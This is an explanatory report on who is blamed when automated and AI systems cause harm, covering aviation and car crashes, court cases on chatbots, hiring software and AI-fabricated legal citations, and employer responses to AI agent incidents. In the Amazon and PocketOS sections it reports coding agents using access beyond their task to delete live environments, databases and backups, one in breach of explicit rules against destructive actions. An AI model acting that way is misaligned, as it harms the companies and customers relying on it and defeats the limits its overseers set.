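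Elish accepts that the pilots had, in principle, enough information and time to recover. She calls them a moral crumple zone because others had put them in a poor position to do so. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses and had little practice at flying by hand. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up, and replacement had begun, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators also cited training and how the aircraft presented information to the crew, but American news reports focused on the crew's loss of "cognitive control". The autopilot had met its certification standard.

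The French courts took almost 17 years to reach a similar view of the companies' part. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial, and in 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. Prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence had caused the crash. They did not prove causation, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

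On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals of Air France and Airbus. According to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), it held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly. Air France had not trained its pilots for iced sensors or told them enough about the danger. The court fined each company €225,000, which is the maximum for corporate manslaughter and less than €1,000 for each person who died.

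Both companies deny criminal liability and have blamed pilot error. Air France's lawyer told the court that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it was unnecessary. Airbus (2026) correctly objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial, although prosecutors asked for convictions on appeal. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law. A lawyer for the families said that another full trial was possible.

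The president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots. In a sense it did, but the court was trying two companies and could not have punished the pilots, who were dead. A court trying a surviving pilot might have divided the responsibility differently. Analysts quoted by Reuters also doubted that the judgment would change how regulators see the crash.

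### The pilot-in-command rule

American aviation law is explicit about who answers for a flight. Federal rule 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for how the aircraft is flown, and gives that pilot the "final authority" over it. Courts have consistently upheld the rule, according to Elish, who objects that it has not changed although pilots now share control with computers and their designers. (The rule did not decide the Flight 447 case, which French courts tried under French criminal law.)

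The rule is easier to defend than her criticism may suggest, because it gives pilots authority along with responsibility. A captain can refuse to take off, change course or turn back. The same rule lets the captain break other flight rules as far as necessary in an emergency that needs immediate action. Captains also hold a licence, train on the type of aircraft they fly and usually have a second pilot beside them.

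Vasquez had some training and could stop the car, but she had little of that authority. She had no say over Uber's decisions to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and to have her work alone in the car. A law that called her the "final authority" over the test would have misdescribed her job.

Tesla drivers fall somewhere in between. They have real control, since they decide when and where to use Autopilot and can override it at any moment. The engineering standard for such systems makes the driver responsible for watching the road and responding to hazards. But these drivers are customers who may never have trained on the system, whereas airlines train and regularly test their pilots. McGee received on-screen warnings and a manual he may not have read.

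Flight 447 shows that a trained pilot can also fail in the few minutes after an autopilot disconnects. Air France had not given the crew practice in handling iced sensors at high altitude. A rule that makes one person responsible works best when that person has practised the task they will have to take over.

### Why the drivers were convicted and the makers paid

In the three car crashes, criminal courts dealt with individuals while companies faced civil claims, partly because the two kinds of case need different evidence. A prosecutor can build a case against a driver from what the driver did in the last few seconds, and carelessness is easy to show if the driver was using a phone. A company's carelessness is usually spread over many decisions by many people, and a prosecutor may struggle to prove that any one of them was criminal. In a civil case, victims need only show that the company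 was more likely than not at fault, and they have a strong reason to pursue whoever can pay.

Criminal law can also reach companies, as it did in France, but the €225,000 penalty there makes almost no difference to Airbus. The American jury's award would hurt a company far more if it survives the appeal. Vasquez and Aziz Riad avoided prison, but a felony conviction and years of supervision are a much heavier burden for one person than the French penalty is for Airbus.

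Who is blamed also seems to depend on how much time has passed. Tempe's police chief was discussing charges against the driver within days of the crash. The *Benavides* verdict came six years after McGee's crash, once lawyers had obtained Tesla's records of his strikeouts, and the Flight 447 convictions took almost three times as long. This fits Elish's expectation that operators are most exposed to blame early on, before anyone has examined the design, but it doesn't prove it, because the cases also differ in country, type of law and what the operator did.

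Four well-known cases cannot establish a trend. The two criminal cases against drivers ended in pleas, and higher courts could still overturn the rulings against Tesla, Airbus and Air France. None of the drivers had the protection that Britain has created for users of authorised self-driving cars, so similar crashes might end differently there.

The bigger problem in applying these cases to overseers of AI agents is that Vasquez and McGee were not watching the road. An overseer who reads what an agent presents and still misses the error has acted differently and may not have been negligent. The Flight 447 pilots are the closest match because they were paying attention but misread a confusing system. The court that considered their crash put all the responsibility on the companies, but no pilot had survived to be judged.

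A camera filmed Vasquez looking down, and McGee admitted that he had been reaching for his phone. The finance clerk who approved the forged bank details was at least looking at the screen, but that may be hard to prove because an approval log contains only clicks and times. A court could see three hundred approvals a few seconds apart as inattention.

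## How have courts treated companies and professionals who relied on AI?

Courts have generally held companies responsible for what their AI systems tell customers. They have also punished lawyers personally for filing false citations that an AI system produced. But no court appears to have ruled on whether someone assigned to oversee an AI agent is personally liable for failing to stop it. The closest rulings concern a chatbot, hiring software and legal research tools.

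The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement in July 2026 on how English law treats harm from AI. It acknowledges a lack of precedent (Hughes-Williams and Brain, *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). American courts have more experience. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a study of 559 federal opinions in which AI played a role in the parties' arguments. The judges relied mainly on existing law, so a court would probably judge the finance clerk by the ordinary rules of negligence.

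One recent appeal did involve an AI agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes such agents. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), the court held that an agent is a "tool, not a person" under the main federal hacking law. English law takes a similar view of AI systems in general. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that liability must fall on a company, employer, professional or individual. Neither point settles whether the clerk or the firm should answer for the forged payment.

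Overseers can be blamed even without court rulings on them. Kiplinger's *Employee Misuse of AI Can Expose Your Business to Civil Liability* lists failing to oversee automated decisions among the employee mistakes that can make a business liable. A client who has lost $100,000 will usually sue the firm, because it can pay, and the firm can discipline the clerk without going to court.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

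In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

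In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada also said that Moffatt, the customer, could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, which implies that a company cannot make its customers responsible for overseeing its chatbot.

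The decision doesn't blame any individual employee, but it also doesn't mention anyone whose job was to check the chatbot's answers, so it doesn't show whether such a person would have taken some of the blame. It doesn't bind other courts, though some have reached similar results. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) discusses a German ruling that held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. Exterro's *SDNY Rules Blaming AI Will Not Absolve Organizations of Liability* reports a similar ruling from a federal court in New York.

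If courts follow this approach, the property-management firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent sent the money. Saying that the clerk approved the payment would help little, because the firm is vicariously liable for the clerk's negligence.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

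American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and it made no difference to her that software did the work. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about it, and unless the vendor counted as their agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

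The claims that survived allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever anyone intended. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to the latest version of the lawsuit. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reports that applicants outside California can use that state's law, because Workday allegedly designed, operated and controlled the tools there. According to Fellows in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026), Lin also allowed a theory that the software may use gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Applicants could make the same complaint about the hypothetical recruitment agent that handles career breaks badly.

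In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still overturn the age ruling. Workday has pointed out that two other federal appeals courts do not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, HR Dive reports.

By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Workday then asked Lin to remove the claim's collective status and to refuse to certify wider classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

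In the filings that Bot Mutiny describes, Workday argues that it only supplied software, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. The company also says that applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison could seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case if it holds up. For overseers, the argument about recruiters is the important one, because it attributes rejections to people like the HR officer who confirms the agent's rankings.

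Those people have some protection from this kind of lawsuit. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit held in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main federal discrimination laws. Congress had exempted small employers, so the judges could not believe that it meant to expose individual employees. They also expected that an employer who had paid damages would "quickly correct" an employee who thought they could break the law with impunity. An HR officer in California who confirmed a biased ranking would therefore probably owe no damages under those laws, partly because the judges relied on employers to deal with the employee. (Other laws can reach individuals, particularly if they discriminate on purpose.)

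An employer's power to overrule the software may help make the vendor liable. In law, an agent must be subject to the control of whoever it acts for, and employers cannot see how Workday's tools reach their results. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) that employers still have enough control because they can switch features off, audit the output and override individual rejections. If courts agree, Workday would find it harder to defend itself by saying that a recruiter might have stepped in.

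### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

Courts are much stricter with individual lawyers. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing generally certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This applies whether a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the text. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* describes the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers used ChatGPT to draft a filing that cited nonexistent cases. The court sanctioned them because they had adopted the output as their own work without checking it. Judges and opponents rely on citations and cannot see how a lawyer produced them, so someone the court can identify must be responsible for checking them.

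In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama punished three lawyers for false citations that one of them had added. Their firm, Butler Snow, was defending a former head of the state's prisons against an inmate's lawsuit. A partner used ChatGPT to add citations to two draft motions and did not verify them. Neither did the colleague who filed the motions or the head of the practice group, whose name was in the signature block. The inmate's lawyers looked up the citations and found they were false. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct.

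This case looks a little like a moral crumple zone because the firm was cleared while three individuals were disgraced. But Elish's term is for people who had limited control, and each of these lawyers could have checked the citations in a legal database, as their opponents did. The head of the practice group is the hardest to judge, since someone in that job may be responsible for more documents than they can read. Even so, he could have asked a colleague to confirm that every case existed, or kept his name off the motions until someone had. The firm's precautions deserved some credit because following them would have prevented the error. Training the finance clerk would deserve less credit if the clerk still had three hundred payments to check.

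A case from April 2026 fits the idea somewhat better. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, removed a court-appointed lawyer from a criminal appeal and denied him his fee. He had admitted that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI legal research product, had fabricated quotations and misrepresented court decisions. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) object that the lawyer lost his fee and his client lost the lawyer who knew the case, while nobody named Thomson Reuters in any proceeding, although it had marketed the product as reliable.

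A lawyer who trusts a specialist tool from a legal publisher has a better excuse than one who trusts ChatGPT, but still not a very good one, because he could have opened the cases and looked for the quotations. The Sixth Circuit did not clear Thomson Reuters when it disciplined a lawyer in this position. A court that disciplines a lawyer does not usually decide whether his software was defective, which would require a separate claim.

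Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite American law firm, filed false citations. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission website, takes this as proof that human review cannot work, arguing that if lawyers of that calibre miss such errors, no reviewer will catch them. That conclusion is hasty, because an invented case is among the easiest AI errors to find once somebody looks it up. A subtle AI misreading of a real case is a harder test of human review, and even a careful lawyer could miss it.

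English rule-makers are considering whether lawyers' present duties are enough. The Civil Justice Council has consulted on the use of AI in court documents that a lawyer must put their name to. New Law Journal reports that one question is whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI. If they did, judges would know which documents to treat with suspicion, but lawyers would still have to check the citations.

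### Are clinicians "liability sinks"?

Doctors are also personally responsible for their decisions, but AI advice about a patient is usually harder to check than a citation. Negligence law broadly compares the doctor with a competent colleague. A doctor can be liable for following bad advice that a competent colleague would have recognised as wrong, or for overriding good advice that a competent colleague would have taken. The patient must also show that the mistake caused the harm. Agreeing with the AI is not a defence in itself, although the mock jurors who judged radiologists were hardest on those who had contradicted an AI that was right.

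The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees risks for professionals in both directions. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, its statement finds that they may be liable for using AI negligently, and also for not using it when a competent member of their profession would have. It adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the line. An injured patient may therefore find it easier to sue the doctor or the hospital than the developer. (The statement is an expert opinion, which courts need not follow, and the maker of a dedicated diagnostic tool could foresee much more than the maker of a general chatbot.)

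Tom Lawton and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, that the usual model for using AI in clinical decisions is unfair to clinicians. The system recommends something and the clinician gives it little more than a sense check, yet the law treats the decision as the clinician's own. The clinician is then liable for advice without enough understanding of, or control over, how the system reached it. Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that leave clinicians room to work out a decision with the patient. They warn about where the law could lead, but do not count doctors who have lost such cases.

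One reply is that doctors can often check an AI system without knowing how it works. A radiologist can read the scan, and a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient again or order another test. This is convincing when the doctor could have reached the answer alone, but much less so when a system predicts a dangerous infection from a combination of hundreds of measurements, because the doctor can't independently reproduce the prediction in time.

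Clinicians often don't pay the damages themselves, which weakens the case for calling them "liability sinks". The trust that runs an English NHS hospital normally pays claims over its employees' negligence. The term fits a doctor in private practice better, because that doctor may depend on their own insurance. The hospital doctor can still face a disciplinary hearing, a complaint to the regulator and the distress of having harmed someone.

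Removing clinicians' liability altogether would also be risky. They would have less reason to check the software's advice, and a patient who could not prove that the software was defective might receive no compensation. Sharing liability with the designer and the hospital would address Lawton's complaint and still give clinicians a reason to check the advice, provided that the patient can prove a claim against the designer and the hospital.

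The worry about liability sinks is most serious when doctors must approve decisions in bulk. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of an algorithm. Cigna disputed the report. *Why Companies Lose AI Liability Cases*, an article by the software vendor Seampoint, says that the supposed overseers at Cigna and another insurer, UnitedHealth, had neither the time nor the authority to do the job. It compares them to a "liability sponge" that absorbs blame without being able to prevent harm. But when patients sued, they sued the insurers, so the doctors' approvals did not protect the companies from lawsuits.

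### Signing and monitoring

The Alabama lawyers and the Cigna doctors both signed off on decisions, but only the lawyers clearly had a realistic chance to check them. Someone who signs a court filing has a finished document, an independent way to test it and, usually, the option of filing later. Someone who monitors an agent may have to find one harmful action among hundreds while the agent keeps working. Rulings about signatories who could have checked are therefore a poor guide to how courts should treat a monitor who was unable to check the agent's actions.

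*Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents that work in the background. When a person asks a chatbot to draft an email, the chain of events is short, and the person decides whether to send it. An agent that sends messages by itself creates a longer and more opaque chain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that supervisors may face liability claims even when agents make too many successive decisions for human review to be practical.

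Mukherjee and Chang (2026) fear in *Operational Agency* that liability will fall on the nearest human the law can recognise, however little control that person had. They are writing about criminal law and use the Uber crash as an example. Civil cases about office work have mostly not followed this pattern so far. Moffatt and Mobley pursued companies, and the individuals whom courts punished were lawyers who had a personal duty and could easily have checked the AI's output.

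An overseer's mistake may still become central to a case against the company. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that carelessness, causation and foreseeability may be difficult to prove when an agent acts autonomously. It is much easier to prove that a clerk missed a forgery when a record shows the clerk's name and the time. The client's lawyers might build their case around that mistake, even if they expect the firm to pay.

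A court that looked only at the forged payment could then wrongly treat the clerk like the lawyers, because a five-minute call to the supplier would have exposed the fraud and the clerk had the power to wait. The clerk had no time, though, to make such a call for every payment that afternoon. That workload ought to count in a negligence claim, but the clerk may need the firm's records to prove it.

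## How have employers assigned blame when AI agents caused damage?

Employers have blamed different parties in the best-known cases. Amazon blamed user error after an outage that involved its own coding agent. The founder of PocketOS, a small software company, was watching when an agent deleted his database, and he blamed the vendors and their whole industry. An ordinary employee who oversees an agent is probably more likely to lose their job than their savings, because employers usually pay for harm to outsiders.

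The explanations in these cases come mostly from companies with a stake in who is blamed, or from employees who spoke anonymously. Courts and accident investigators, by contrast, examine evidence from several sides before they assign fault.

### Amazon and Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, carry out some changes. According to GeekWire, those people said the agent had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software, settings and machines that a service runs on. Deleting an environment takes the service down.

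A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", meaning that someone had more permissions than they should have. Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It had already told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this employee had "broader permissions than expected".

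Amazon also said the Financial Times had exaggerated the damage. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about which part of Amazon the second incident involved.

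Amazon's account of the December outage and that of the newspaper's sources can both be true, because Amazon explained why a deletion was possible and the sources explained why one happened. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Amazon has a good point about permissions. Companies restrict access to live systems because people and programs can make mistakes. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that probably neither a person nor an AI should have that much access without a colleague's review.

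The claim that any tool could have caused the outage is weaker. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that instruction into it, and an engineer working by hand would probably hesitate. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro itself chose deletion as a way to solve a problem. Excessive permissions are fairly safe as long as nobody means to use them, but an agent may use whatever access it has to finish a task, and calling the outage "user error" leaves out that difference between an agent and other tools.

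It is also unclear which user made the error, because someone who never used Kiro may have set the permissions of the engineer who started it. After the outage, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that the company could have done more itself. A second person's approval might have prevented the outage, and only Amazon could have required it. The President's Commission rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident for a similar reason.

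Amazon had designed and deployed the agent and also employed the engineer, so it was not neutral in choosing whether to blame the tool or the user. Blaming Kiro could have put off the customers who pay for it. Engadget reports that managers had also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracked how many employees adopted the tool. An engineer under such pressure has less freedom to decide that a job is too risky for an agent.

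Amazon didn't name the engineer or anyone else, and its statement doesn't mention any disciplinary action. The company describes its internal review of such incidents as a way to learn from them. The engineer may still have been disciplined, since employers seldom announce such action.

### The March outages

Less than three weeks after that rebuttal, Amazon was in a similar dispute about its shopping website. The site had four serious incidents in one week, and during one of them customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was prepared for, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

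Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, reportedly told staff that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its own systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation is fuller than the one Amazon gave in February because it identifies a failure by the company as well as the engineer's.

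Even so, the blame for bad advice from an old wiki page could also fall on whoever let the page go out of date and whoever connected the AI tool to it. Whether the engineer was careless depends partly on whether the tool showed the source of its advice and the page's age. Amazon's statement does not say whether it did.

The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) attributes a similar plan to an email from Treadwell. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Treadwell may have meant something milder by "controlled friction," or Amazon may have dropped a plan it had discussed. The only new check of this kind that Amazon has confirmed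 is the peer review it added after the December outage.

A sign-off rule would change who is exposed to blame by making the senior engineer the designated overseer of every change they approve. The rule can prevent outages if the engineer has time to read the changes. But an Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people are becoming so reliant on AI that they stop reviewing code. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, only 48 per cent said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96 per cent did not trust it to work correctly. (The survey's publisher sells software that checks code.) A company that knows developers do not always check AI-assisted code can hardly treat one engineer's missed check as unforeseeable.

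### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It then found a token (a key that gives software access to a service) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data.

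*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's customers temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The deletion happened too quickly for him to intervene.

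The agent's instructions forbade destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. Its answer is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, and it has no practical value as an admission of fault because nobody can make the agent compensate anyone for the outage.

Besides the agent, Crane blamed an industry that he said connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. He also complained that Railway gave no warning that the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains, could also delete data. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, he wrote that he would never have stored the token had he known this. The site calls Railway's design a terrible idea, but also questions PocketOS's decision to keep the token where the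 agent could find it.

Railway's first point resembled Amazon's. In Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company explains that the request carried a valid token, so its system carried it out as it would for any other program. But Railway then described several weaknesses of its own:

- The token had the broadest access available. Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.
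- Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, whereas a deletion request from a program took effect immediately.
- The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway kept separate copies for disasters.

Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) interprets this response as an apparent admission of some culpability. When the article was published, the site had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their contribution. Railway had the most obvious fix to offer, but the agent's designers also owed an explanation of why the agent could ignore its instruction against destructive actions.

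Crane had far more control than the finance clerk because he could choose the agent, the cloud provider and where to keep his keys. But he apparently did not know what the token could do, and a provider that offers a key with broad permissions and no clear warning should expect some customers to store it carelessly. It seems fair to divide responsibility for the deletion among PocketOS, Railway and the agent's designers.

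His position as founder may have mattered as much as the facts, because he could publish his own account and had no manager to contradict it. If an employee at a large company had left the same token in a file and let an agent find it, the company could have called the deletion "user error" with about as much justification as Amazon had.

People who are free to tell their own story sometimes blame themselves. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. Nolan traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both prepare and carry out the changes.

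Grigorev's self-criticism is reasonable because Claude Code has settings that let users require approval for particular actions, and he was free to use them. The clerk could not have changed the payment agent like this. Before holding up Grigorev as a model of taking responsibility, an employer should check whether its own staff have the same settings and permission to change them.

### When the agent has a job title

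Even before an AI agent causes any damage, a company can change how responsible its staff feel by what it calls the agent. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Twenty-three per cent said their organisation already lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

The preliminary paper gives an example that closely matches the clerk's job. A firm creates an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, with a job description and monthly performance reviews. The agent matches invoices to orders and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must approve every payment before it is made.

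To test whether the label matters, Wiles and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budgets and HR managers checked job descriptions. The introduction attributed the drafts to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex, but the drafts were identical in all three versions. The analysis covers 813 managers who completed the task and passed an attention check.

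Across the whole sample, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It made a difference only among managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts:

| Outcome for these managers | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Share asking for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
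| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

Accuracy fell by about 16 per cent, measured by a score that combines the share of errors managers found with the share of flagged passages that were really wrong. Asking for another review was often sensible, since managers typically caught less than half of the errors. But a second review helps only if the second reviewer reads carefully instead of assuming that the first one did.

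These results need some caution. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers worked in organisations with agents on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each version. The evidence for the change in accountability is also weaker than for the other two effects, because the difference between these managers and the rest was significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. Organisations that put agents on their charts also tend to be larger, but Wiles and colleagues found that neither company size, industry nor managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern.

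The findings are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants held a bank employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI rather than a person. Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two labels for the same AI. Someone could feel more responsible for an AI's work than for a human colleague's, and still feel less responsible once their employer starts calling the AI a colleague.

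The label creates a gap between how responsible people feel and who can face consequences, which Wiles and colleagues call an "accountability wedge". Krass's article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake, as they might about an employee, but the agent cannot lose a bonus or a job, and a customer cannot sue it.

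If the property-management firm had listed its payment agent as a member of the finance team, the clerk might have treated the invoices as a colleague's finished work and checked them less carefully. After the fraud, the clerk or the firm would have to take on the responsibility that the clerk had assigned to the agent, and the firm would decide how much of it to accept. The clerk would be held responsible for carelessness that the firm's label had encouraged.

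Wiles and colleagues recommend that each agent have a human who is explicitly accountable for it, along with minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. Employees would then at least know in advance who answers for a mistake. But this would not give the accountable person the knowledge, observation, control and power to intervene that Passi and Singh consider necessary for oversight, so a firm that names someone and changes nothing else has mainly decided whom to blame.

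### What an employee can lose

Once the firm has compensated the client, it may want the clerk to repay some of the $100,000. Its power to demand this varies considerably between countries.

German labour courts limit what employers can recover from employees who cause a loss at work. An employee who was slightly negligent owes nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between employer and employee, considering factors such as the employee's pay, the risks of the job and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. An employee who was grossly negligent usually has to pay in full, although courts can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to their pay. Courts don't reduce the amount for an employee who caused the harm deliberately.

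If the client sued a German clerk directly, the clerk could ask the firm to cover the share it would have to bear under these rules. The clerk could also argue that the firm had contributed to the loss by expecting one person to check three hundred payments. A court might still treat approving an unfamiliar account number as ordinary negligence and make the clerk pay part of the damages.

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs, and employees cannot waive this right. If the client sued the clerk personally, the firm would therefore normally have to cover the damages and defence costs. But the same code makes employees liable to their employer for a "culpable degree of negligence".

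English law gives employees less formal protection. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the driver in the company's name. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the driver had to repay the money. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded in the loss or caused it wilfully. English employees therefore depend partly on insurers keeping to that agreement, and an employer without insurance could still sue.

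Even under these rules, the clerk could lose the job. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A Californian firm could therefore dismiss the clerk even if it had to pay the client's entire claim. German firms with more than ten staff generally need a justification to dismiss someone who has worked there for more than six months. If the reason is careless work, the firm must usually have given a warning first. The clerk could also argue that dismissal was excessive given the workload.

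Losing a job can easily cost more than paying a share of the damages. If the clerk earns $50,000 a year and takes four months to find another job, the lost pay is almost $17,000 before any unemployment benefit, compared with $10,000 in damages for a 10 per cent share of the fault. A dismissed clerk loses the whole job even when their share of the fault is small, whereas a court can reduce damages to match that share. An employer that accepts part of the blame can instead give the clerk a warning or move them to other work.

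The clerk may also find it harder to contest a dismissal than a claim for damages. In a lawsuit, the clerk's lawyer could demand the firm's records on staffing and how the agent handled bank details, but the manager who set the workload may also be the person who decides, in an internal meeting, whether the clerk was careless. An overseer who complained about the workload in writing before anything went wrong would be in a better position, because the firm could not easily say it didn't know.

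## When do regulators punish a named individual?

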